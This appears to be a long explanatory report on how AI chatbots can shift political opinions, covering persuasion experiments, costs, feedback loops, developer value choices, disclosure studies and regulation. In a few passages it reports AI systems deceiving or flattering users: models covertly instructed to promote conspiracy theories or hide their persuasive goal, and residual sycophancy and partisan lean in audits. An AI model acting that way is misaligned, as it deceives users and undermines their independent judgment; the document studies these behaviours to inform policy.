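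### The sceptical case

Simon argues that one obstacle to mass persuasion is getting people's attention. Ben Tappin, who worked on the *Science* experiments, develops this point in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025). A message's total effect is its effect per person multiplied by the number of people who see it, and in practice the number of viewers varies far more. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Suppose an ordinary video about the bus depot moves viewers by 1 point and reaches 50,000 people, while a more persuasive one moves them by 3 points and reaches 1,000. The ordinary video has nearly 17 times the total effect.

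Conversations are at a disadvantage when effects are added up across a society. Tappin points out in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that far fewer people may be willing to discuss politics with a chatbot for five or ten minutes than to watch a 30-second advertisement.

People also resist messages that do reach them. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that humans are much less gullible than is often thought. They compare a claim with what they already believe and consider whether the speaker is competent and has a reason to mislead them. On his account, propaganda mostly works on people who were already inclined to agree with it.

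Rival messages also compete. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. The average effect in their own nine experiments, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, was also zero. A summary by PoliSciData gives two exceptions. Campaigns can persuade people when a candidate holds unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invests heavily in finding persuadable voters. They can also have an effect long before election day, but it tends to fade.

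These experiments measure what one more contact adds to a campaign already under way. If one party stopped campaigning, the other party's leaflets might begin to change votes. Fox News did change votes, perhaps because its viewers chose to watch it and watched day after day.

Even a changed opinion may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes are correlated with its effects on behaviour. Persuasion strategy also seemed to matter less for behaviour than for attitudes, so the researchers suggest that the main obstacle may be getting people to engage at all.

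### What it costs to persuade a voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate the cost of that obstacle. In two experiments with more than 10,000 Americans, conversations with Claude changed policy views about as much as campaign videos did. In the first experiment, on immigration, the conversations and the videos each raised support for lower college fees for immigrants in the country illegally by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points of that increase remained a month later.

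The researchers then tried recruiting people to talk to a chatbot, both through ads on Meta's social media sites, with and without a $1 payment, and through a paid survey panel. They compared the cost with that of unskippable YouTube ads.

| Method | Cost per viewing or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
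| Chatbot, unpaid, through Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, with a $1 payment, through Meta | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a survey panel | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Simon cites the published version of the estimate, which puts the range for chatbots at $48 to $75. In both versions, the chatbot's advantage depends on the third column. Chen and colleagues assumed that an advertisement keeps only 1% of its experimental effect in the real world, while a chatbot keeps all of it. The 1% was the lowest answer from the 12 academics and campaign professionals they asked about advertisements. The median answer was 14%, which would reduce the cost of persuading a voter by advertisement to about $7.

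Some difference between the two assumptions is reasonable, because people who reply to a chatbot are paying attention, while people waiting for a YouTube video may not be. But the researchers acknowledge that people on the survey panel were more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. The Meta figures also count anyone who sent the chatbot even one message. Counting only people who sent at least two raises the $53 to about $73. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who changed her mind about a policy, which may not change her vote.

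Newer models could lower the cost. In the later comparison by Chen and colleagues, conversations were about one and a half times as effective as a campaign video. If recruitment costs stayed the same and the effects faded at the same rate, that would reduce the $48 to roughly $30.

The finding that it is hard to reach many people is more certain than the price estimate. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, 73, or fewer than one in a hundred, sent at least two messages in a conversation. The researchers calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000 of them, or 0.04%. The survey panel has only about 110,000 active American users, so conversations with all of them would persuade about 5,500.

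### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns could try this at scale in the American midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes AI agents that text voters, answer from material the campaign has supplied and score each voter's support from 0 to 100. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, said its more than 3 million texts had led to over 35,000 conversations, a response rate of about 1.2%. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and had conversations with about 400 people. If 5% of them changed their minds for a month, as in the cost estimate, he would have gained about 20 supporters.

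Vector's Marty Santalucia told CBS News that 10% to 20% of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, several times as long as the conversations in the experiments. He sells the service, and nobody has published a controlled test of its effect. Parsi used the service partly to find voters who disagreed with him, then phoned them himself.

According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*, researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project counted close to 300 AI-generated advertisements, mostly sponsored by Republicans. Campaigns spent over $187 million promoting them, up from about $50,000 in 2024. At least two of the candidates they attacked won. One advertisement showed James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon, and another showed Abdul El-Sayed, in Michigan, laughing at cards celebrating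 the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Foreign campaigns had trouble finding an audience. The analysis firm Graphika found that three groups of accounts linked to China got most of their attention from within their own circles. A Russian operation used more than 50 fake accounts and over 150,000 posts on X to target American, Israeli and French elections at once.

These results fit the sceptical case but are weak evidence for it. Talarico might have won by more without the advertisement, and there was no comparable group of voters who weren't exposed to it. The advertisements also used AI to make pictures cheaply, so the results may not apply to chatbots that answer questions. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat is a gradual loss of trust in institutions, which election results can't measure.

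### Influence that people ask for

Campaigns have to interrupt people, but the resident went to the chatbot herself. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, so its developer has already solved the attention problem that Simon and Tappin describe. The resident may also return next month to ask about a school closure, and later about a bypass, and the same lean could affect each answer.

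People doubt a builder's leaflet because they can see what the builder has to gain. A chatbot's answers show no such obvious motive, so Mercier's account of how people judge speakers applies less well to chatbots.

Individual errors won't cancel out if they all come from one source. Suppose 10,000 residents of a town each misjudge a proposal to build flats by about 20 points, some too favourably and some too harshly, for unrelated reasons. Their average will typically be off by only 0.2 points, because independent errors shrink with the square root of the number of people (20 ÷ √10,000). But if answers from the same AI system also move every resident 1 point towards building, the average moves by 1 point, however many residents there are. That shift could be the largest error in the town's average opinion, even if it is too small to notice in any one person.

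*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that most people will keep consuming little political news, with or without AI, and that AI is more likely to reinforce existing habits than to transform them. This is a serious objection, because people can use a chatbot every day without asking it about politics. The effect also depends on what the chatbot replaces. Tappin describes experiments in which people who explored crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT ended up better informed than people who did no research, but no better than people who searched the internet. If the resident would otherwise have read a newspaper with the same emphasis on rents, using the chatbot made no difference.

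### A model of the total

Both sides can put their assumptions into one formula:

**population shift = share of people exposed × average shift among them × share of the shift that persists**

The average shift should be measured against what people would otherwise have read. Kalla's eight-week field experiment gives two possible values for this shift, about 1 percentage point for covert arguments in everyday use and 21 points for one open conversation. Replies to campaign texts suggest that about 1% of voters would accept an open conversation. The table assumes that a third of voters use a system with a slight lean.

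| Case | Share exposed | Average shift | Share that persists | Population shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight lean in everyday use | One third | 1 point | 100% | 0.33 points |
| Open persuasion | 1% | 21 points | 100% | 0.21 points |
| Slight lean, months after people stop using the system | One third | 1 point | 14% | 0.05 points |
| Open persuasion, months after the conversation | 1% | 21 points | 14% | 0.03 points |

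If the council put the depot to a vote of 30,000 residents, 100 people would change sides, going by the first row, or 63, going by the second. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin would change by 200 or 126 votes. That would change the result only if the vote were very close.

The 14% is the share of the AI's effect that remained in the longest follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues. They measured agreement on a scale of 0 to 100, so applying the 14% to people who change sides gives only a rough estimate.

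The first row is also uncertain, because Kalla's covert effect could be due to chance. If the true figure were half a point, the everyday lean would produce 0.17 points, less than open persuasion. The "share exposed" in that row should cover everyone who uses the chatbot, because his average probably already includes people who never mentioned the policy.

Repetition could make the everyday effect larger. If people see a leaning answer every week, each answer adds a shift, while the earlier ones fade. The total stops growing when the weekly loss equals the weekly gain:

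**lasting shift = weekly shift ÷ (1 − share of the shift that survives each week)**

In the *Science* experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after a month, equivalent to losing about a fifth every week. At that rate, weekly answers that each moved people by 0.2 points would add up to a lasting shift of about 1 point. That total could be higher, because the part of an effect that survives the first month seems to fade more slowly. It could also be much lower, since people may learn nothing new from the twentieth answer with the same emphasis. No experiment has yet measured which happens with political opinions.

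### Rival systems with opposite leans

The model assumes that everybody exposed moves in the same direction. Suppose instead that a third of voters use a system that moves them 1 point towards building, and another third use one that moves them 1 point away from it. The average opinion does not change, just as it would not if two opposing campaigns sent out equally persuasive leaflets. But the two groups are 2 points further apart, and a survey that reported only the town's average would show no effect from AI.

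Opposite leans cancel fully only if the systems have equal effects and equally large audiences. If 30% of voters used the first system and 5% used the second, the town would still move by 0.25 points towards building. If both systems leaned the same way, having two developers would not reduce the effect at all. This is realistic, because different companies separately collected training texts with nearly the same politics.

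People might also choose a system that suits them, as they choose newspapers. Supporters and opponents of the flats would then each get answers that favour their side. Competition between developers would protect average opinion from any one company's values, but it would also make residents less likely to start from the same facts.

### Feedback between models and their users

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno worry that a model's values could reach later models through its users. Whether a lean in those values would grow depends on how much of it each new model picks up this way. If each picks up a tenth of the previous model's lean, the total settles at about 1.11 times the original (1 + 0.1 + 0.01 and so on). It would grow without limit only if each model passed on all of its lean, or more.

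Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, examine a version of this loop that depends on people counting the same evidence twice. They use "lock-in" for a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade away. In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how much the flats would reduce local rents:

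1. Each person regularly collects a little evidence of her own, which is accurate on average but noisy.
2. The AI learns what everybody believes, combines it and tells everybody the result.
3. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains her own belief, so she becomes more confident than she should be.
4. The AI learns these overconfident beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

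Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's, where 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. If (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, they are certain not to, because new evidence adds a fixed amount of confidence each round, while the confidence that people and the AI pass back and forth multiplies. The group's early errors eventually outweigh everything it learns later.

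With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. With a million users, the weights could be tiny and still cross it, though the researchers note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The model leaves out conversations between people and the possibility that someone notices the double counting.

Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation in which a small OpenAI model played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people's starting opinions came from a Reddit debating forum and covered four subjects, including whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four, opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language as well as in equations. But the simulated people were told how far to trust the authority, and real people can consult other sources.

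The third part of the paper uses 837,989 real conversations from a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models for about a year. The researchers measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. They expected variety to start falling faster whenever the site switched to a newer model, since that model would have learned from more recent human data. Gradual changes in who used the site should not cause a sudden bend on the date of a switch. The trend turned downward at all three switches they could test.

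Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. People might, for example, have used a new version for a narrower range of tasks because it was better at them, without changing their beliefs. No one traced an idea from a user's message into a later model and back to other users, as a feedback loop would require. The evidence justifies testing for lock-in with a randomised experiment, but it doesn't show that lock-in has begun.

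Lock-in would not necessarily favour developers' values either. The loop in the paper strengthens whatever the group believed early on, which might be a popular mistake that no company wanted.

### When a supplier has more power than a newspaper owner

The owner of a town's only newspaper can refuse to print letters opposing new flats and fill the front page with arguments for building them. But opponents can print leaflets, and everyone can see the front page and complain about it. An AI supplier can influence a dispute through the slant of its model's ordinary answers and by deciding which positions the model will argue on users' behalf. Hackenburg and colleagues emphasise the second, which gives the supplier influence even when both sides can use the best model.

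The supplier has more power than the newspaper owner if four conditions hold together:

- A larger share of people rely on its system, and they do not check the answers elsewhere.
- Rival systems lean the same way, or people find it hard to switch to them.
- Outsiders can't easily detect the lean.
- People on the other side of a dispute can't get an equally good system to argue for them.

If the first condition fails, the newspaper owner may well have more power, because he chooses what to show readers who never asked about the depot, while most chatbots still respond only when asked.

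The fourth condition doesn't seem to hold at present. The latest tests by Chen and colleagues suggest that a campaign that couldn't use the most persuasive model would lose about a sixth of its effect by using the second best, and over a third by using the weakest of the four. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a small, openly available model could match an older leading one after training for persuasion. They had feared that ever larger models would give a growing advantage to whoever controlled them. Cheap persuasion from small models could even help a residents' group compete with a building firm.

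The first two conditions are harder to judge. OpenAI claims that people spend far more time on ChatGPT than on all other AI apps combined, but nobody has measured how often they rely on it alone for a contested question. The third condition holds for most users, who see only their own answers, although researchers can measure a model's lean from outside.

A government can create several of these conditions without owning a company. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* lists state control over AI development among the ways AI could most affect politics, because a regime can build its preferred account of events into the technology. If every chatbot in a country must satisfy the same censor, a user who switches from one company's chatbot to another's may get the same omissions.

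## What developers should do with this influence

A company has to decide how its chatbot answers even if it has few rivals and little wish to influence anyone. Microsoft's designers found this with Zo, a chatbot that played a quirky 21-year-old and entertained more than a million people between 2016 and 2019. Brinkman and Grudin (2024) report in *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* that small design decisions influenced users in ways the team had not expected. If someone began to flirt, for example, Zo could treat the message as English practice from a language learner, steer a probable teenager towards friendship, or impose a timeout on an adult seeking explicit content. They argue that designers who realise they are shaping behaviour "can't easily avoid considering how to shape it".

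Applied to contested questions, the argument runs:

1. A chatbot's answer affects what some users believe or do.
2. Refusing to answer also affects them, as does giving both sides equal space or leaving out any judgment.
3. The developer can foresee this, and it decides which of these the chatbot does.
4. The developer therefore can't avoid influencing users, and is responsible for how it does so.

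The second step is persuasive. If the chatbot refuses to discuss the bus depot, the resident may sign whichever petition reaches her first. Giving the two cases equal space makes them look equally strong, even if they aren't. Leaving out judgment can also mislead. Brinkman and Grudin report that when someone asked one chatbot for the thesis of Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, it gave an accurate account with no hint that what Hitler wrote was false or widely considered reprehensible.

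But influence can be unavoidable and still be small. Eight weeks of deliberate covert argument barely changed attitudes in Kalla's experiment, so the choice between two honest ways of ordering an answer may hardly matter to any one user. The choice matters more as a policy applied to everyone who asks. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them.

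Developers can't avoid influencing users, but some kinds of influence are worse than others. A librarian has to put some books at eye level, but that leaves readers freer than removing the rest would. Suppose a resident could get either of two answers about the depot that lean equally towards building. One gives its sources, names school places as the neighbours' main objection and offers to say more about them. The other ends by telling her to sign. She can notice the lean and correct for it much more easily with the first answer.

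Anthropic generally holds Claude to a higher standard when it acts without instructions than when it does what someone asked. By that standard, a slant the resident didn't ask for needs a better justification than a one-sided speech she requested for the council meeting.

### Neutrality between contested views

If a user asks whether abortion is wrong, a neutral chatbot would set out the main arguments, about the moral status of the fetus and a woman's right to decide what happens to her body, and give no verdict. The best reason for this is that people disagree about abortion largely because they hold different values. No expert can settle that disagreement for them, and nobody gave a software company the authority to try. Many doctors and teachers keep their politics out of their work for a similar reason, though each of them reaches far fewer people than a chatbot does.

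A developer has to decide which questions are contested before it can be neutral about them. Axios' *AI's next fight is over whose values it should hold* (January 2024) gives the example of Donald Trump's claim that the 2020 election was stolen. Many Americans believed it, but a chatbot that gave each side equal space would present a false claim as an open question. Even on abortion, which is contested, a chatbot has to choose between words such as "fetus" and "unborn child".

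Withholding a verdict can also make a model's bias harder to notice. Users of a model that consistently gives one side the better arguments might be safer if it stated an opinion, because they would know which bias to allow for. A developer that wants neutrality therefore has to measure what its model emphasises as well as stop it from taking sides.

### Accuracy first

A chatbot required to be accurate doesn't have to treat both sides equally. It would say plainly that abortion does not cause breast cancer, whichever side that helps. Outsiders can check such answers. Costello and colleagues also found that instructing a model to be accurate made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories.

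No fact settles whether abortion is wrong, and an answer about it can be one-sided without containing a false sentence. It might describe the medical complications of abortion in detail and barely mention those of pregnancy. Anthropic tries to address this by asking Claude never to create a false impression, even through technically true statements or selective emphasis. This standard is much harder to check than the truth of each sentence, because somebody has to decide what a fair selection would be.

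To make a model accurate, developers also have to decide which sources it should rely on. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence, even when the evidence conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. This protects users when an official body is wrong, but it depends on the model to recognise those cases.

### Support for the user's own reasoning

A chatbot could instead help the user work out her own answer. It might ask whether her objection to abortion depends on the stage of pregnancy, and whether it also applies to discarding embryos after fertility treatment. It could then give her the best argument against whatever position she reaches. Two users could come to opposite conclusions this way, so the method doesn't depend on the developer being right about abortion. It might also help them think better about the next question.

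Instructing chatbots not to make recommendations may not be enough to leave people's values alone. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending anything, but the values people relied on still shifted. A chatbot can still influence what people think about through the questions it asks.

Many people also want an answer. Someone with a clinic appointment tomorrow may need to know the legal time limit, and questions about her principles would burden her. Brinkman and Grudin found that many people talked to Zo for advice, and that people felt let down when later chatbots denied having opinions and gave no advice. A company that supports independent thought instead of providing ready answers may lose users to one that provides them.

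### Many systems, or values that users choose

If people could choose among assistants with different values, no single company would steer everyone's thinking. A Catholic assistant might say that abortion is wrong, a feminist one might say that it is a woman's right, and users would know which values each one had. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that the company would be open to adjusting answers for different users or countries. He said it would stay out of a market only in extreme cases, such as a government that wanted all gay people killed.

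Adjusting answers by country is very different from letting users choose. A government that bans abortion might demand answers that defend the ban, and a woman who disagreed with the ban would get those answers anyway.

Letting users choose also has a drawback, because someone who picks an assistant for its view on abortion may never encounter the best argument against that view. Many people would also never change the setting. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, about three-quarters of users had kept the default feed, so the company's choice still applied to them.

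### Public choice of values

Gabriel and colleagues think the principles that govern an assistant should be the "outcome of fair deliberation at the societal level". They include laws, norms and ethical standards among these principles, and want assistants to respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society. Before its 2018 referendum on abortion, Ireland had an assembly of randomly selected citizens consider the issue. A similar assembly could decide how chatbots should discuss abortion, which would give the people affected a say they currently lack. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that Anthropic does not specify who has to approve changes to the constitution, although he thinks it is too early to make changes difficult.

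A public decision could still be oppressive. A majority might require every chatbot to take its side on abortion, and a government could claim to speak for the public while censoring its critics. Companies also sell the same model in countries that would decide differently. The danger is smaller if the public decides only on procedures, such as what a company must test and disclose, and not on which positions chatbots take.

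At a minimum, people need to know what companies have decided. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Axios that the public often can't see how companies make these choices or whom they consult. She proposed something like the Santa Clara Principles, which set transparency standards for companies that moderate online content.

These five answers apply to different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Accuracy applies to the claim about breast cancer, and neutrality to the verdict on abortion. User choice and public choice are about who sets the rule. The most defensible default is probably for the chatbot to correct factual errors, give the strongest arguments on each side, help the user reason if she wants help, and withhold its own verdict. If she asks for a one-sided essay, the chatbot can write it, because she knows what she asked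 for.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic released the current version of its constitution in January 2026. The company uses it at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce training data. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its *Model Spec*, which it revised several times in 2025. The table compares the constitution with the 2025 versions of the *Model Spec*.

| Subject | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's *Model Spec* |
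|---|---|---|
| Political questions | Claude discusses the arguments but by default keeps any opinion on issues such as abortion to itself | The model is objective by default and describes significant views fairly, with attention to how well supported they are |
| Manipulation | Claude relies on evidence, sound argument and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, and does not exploit psychological weaknesses | The model does not steer users towards an agenda of its own, whether by manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis |
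| Flattery | Claude tells no white lies and does not offer empty validation | The model helps users instead of flattering them, and the facts it gives do not depend on how they phrase a question |
| Independence of thought | Claude encourages independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and avoids making people's views more alike | The model helps users make their own decisions and does not encourage emotional reliance |

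The two companies make similar promises. OpenAI also says that refusing to discuss controversial topics may steer users, which fits the argument that silence has effects.

Anthropic allows other companies to change some of Claude's defaults. A debating app, for example, can turn off balanced answers so that students can practise against a one-sided opponent. But Anthropic does not allow these companies to use Claude to give users false information that could deceive them.

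Anthropic generally prefers to develop a model's judgment over giving it strict rules, partly because it thinks narrow rules can affect a model's behaviour more broadly. For example, it fears that training Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation might produce a model that protects itself at the user's expense. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* objects that this approach gives Claude a professional's discretion without the accountability that makes professionals trustworthy, since nobody can revoke its licence or hold it liable for a bad decision.

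*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, also criticises Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic. That loyalty might affect its answers to researchers investigating the company or users comparing Claude with its competitors. Anthropic tells Claude not to favour the company's interests when deciding how to help people, but it also tells Claude to weigh reputational and political harm to Anthropic, and the two instructions could conflict. Researchers could test whether loyalty affects Claude's answers by comparing what it says about Anthropic with what it says about rival companies.

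### Promises and behaviour

Anthropic concedes that Claude might not always live up to its constitution, and outside tests have found cases where it doesn't. When Costello and colleagues secretly told Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, Claude complied far more often. That looks like a serious failure under Anthropic's own rule against deceiving users. But the test involved deliberate misuse, so it doesn't show which model is fairer when a user asks an ordinary question.

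On ordinary political questions, ChatGPT hardly ever recommended a vote in the Princeton audits, which is a fairly good result for OpenAI. But it leaned slightly towards the user's own party, which is hard to reconcile with an objective default.

The evidence on flattery is weaker because the outside tests used older models and the newer figures for Claude come from Anthropic. Those newer figures still show some sycophancy. The promise to encourage independent thinking is the hardest to check, because researchers would have to follow people for months to see whether users of a model trained to do this became better at thinking for themselves.

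### Labels, disclosures and warnings

Even if a model's conduct can't be relied on, telling people about the model might still protect them. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested authorship labels on written arguments. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested both labels and disclosures of the chatbot's aim in live conversations. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested warning people that a model might be trying to persuade them.

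| What researchers told people | Participants in the whole study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote this text | 1,601 Americans | No significant change in an average shift of 9.7 points |
| This chatbot's messages are AI-generated | 1,500 British adults | A shift of 13.1 points, compared with 12.6 without the label |
| The same, plus the chatbot's persuasive purpose and instructions | The same 1,500 | A shift of 6.3 points |
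| Language models can be prompted to persuade and may be selective | 3,208 Americans | A shift about half as large, by the main estimate |

Nearly 95% of those who saw the authorship label believed it, yet support for the policies differed by only 0.1 points between people who saw the AI label and people who saw none. But Gallegos and colleagues could have missed a difference of about a point, and their label described the author as an "expert AI model", which may have offset any distrust. They also ran the study in 2024, when people knew less about AI.

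Labels do reduce belief in posts with AI-made images. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, they lowered belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 SD. A picture of a flooded depot is no longer evidence of a flood once you learn that an AI made it, whereas an argument about rents is just as sound or unsound if an AI wrote it.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment in the last week of July 2026. A chatbot, instructed to hide its goal, used facts and evidence to argue for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label. Another saw a card before the conversation and a banner during it, both identifying the content as AI-generated. For the third group, the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

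This disclosure cut the shift by about 6.8 points (uncertainty range 4.4 to 9.2). People who saw it silently argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier. They also supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. Participants had to stay for at least two rounds of messages, so the experiment can't show how many would have closed the chat on reading the card.

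Orchinik and Rand warned people that language models can sound confident without being balanced and may emphasise one side, a warning that required no knowledge of the particular chatbot. Participants discussed denser housing with a model in one experiment and one of 15 political topics in the other. Combining the two experiments, the researchers estimate that warnings reduced the shift by 48%, while trust in AI generally did not fall significantly.

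The warning does seem to help, but "about half" is a rough figure. Measured in points, the combined reduction was 2.1, only about a quarter of the average shift of 8.4 without a warning. The two calculations give different weight to topics on which people moved a little or a lot. The models also usually argued against people's starting views, so some of the shift was probably regression to the mean, which no warning would prevent. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

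### Why disclosing intent may work where labels fail

In the British experiment, 98% to 99% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, including those who saw no label, so the label could hardly have changed much. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing one.

Learning the chatbot's purpose changes what the resident can infer from its arguments. Suppose it gives her ten reasons to support the flats and none against. She may conclude that there is little to say against them if she thinks it looked for reasons on both sides. But once she knows it was instructed to win her support, she can't infer anything from the missing objections, and she has a reason to look for them herself. The disclosure makes the ten reasons no less true, which may be why half the effect remained.

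Knowing which side the model would take seems to matter less. Orchinik and Rand told some participants the direction of the argument as well, and this made no detectable difference. People could probably tell the direction within a message or two.

Warnings failed in the co-writing experiments, perhaps because the assistant's suggestions became part of people's own sentences and there was no opponent to argue with. In *Just the Facts*, announcing the intention to persuade did not help people resist either. But those conversations corrected conspiracy theories, so there were few good counterarguments to find.

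Disclosure has a drawback when the arguments are sound. If a health service used a chatbot to encourage vaccination, disclosure might also halve the chatbot's effect and make people think worse of the health service. Repeated notices could become less effective too as people get used to dismissing them.

Disclosing a developer's intentions is also of little use against latent bias, which nobody intended. The developer could instead disclose measurements of the bias. For example, the chatbot might tell the resident that in tests its answers about housing plans usually gave more space to rents than to schools. Unlike a general warning, this would identify what might be missing, but researchers would need to test whether people act on it.

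### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) notes that two US bills introduced in 2023 would have required labels on AI-made content, but Congress did not pass them. Such rules won't make chatbots much less persuasive, judging by the evidence from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr.

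Rauchfleisch and Jungherr prefer the approach of the EU's regulation on political advertising, which does not cover chatbots. It requires advertisers to identify political advertisements, name their sponsors, and explain how they use personal data to choose who sees them. A similar rule for chatbots would depend on companies and campaigns honestly describing their instructions to the chatbots, so the two researchers want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

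Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans some practices outright. Its ban on manipulation applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
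- This causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5 also bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A chatbot that deceived an elderly man into selling his house for half its value might well meet the conditions. The answer about the depot would not, because its reasons were accurate and the resident lost, at most, a balanced view. A covert political campaign is a harder case, since a court would have to decide whether a changed vote counts as significant harm.

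The American government has instead set conditions on the language models it buys. An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires those models to follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave federal agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

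The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Supporters of those policies would say that the government has taken a side while demanding neutrality. A developer faces the same difficulty when it decides what counts as contested. The order does not regulate models sold to the public, though a company that sells one model to everybody may apply the same standard throughout. The neutrality rule covers only judgments that developers build in intentionally, not a lean that a model picks up unnoticed from its training text. Neither the order nor Article 5 would therefore stop a chatbot from putting rents before school places, and that choice stays with the developer.
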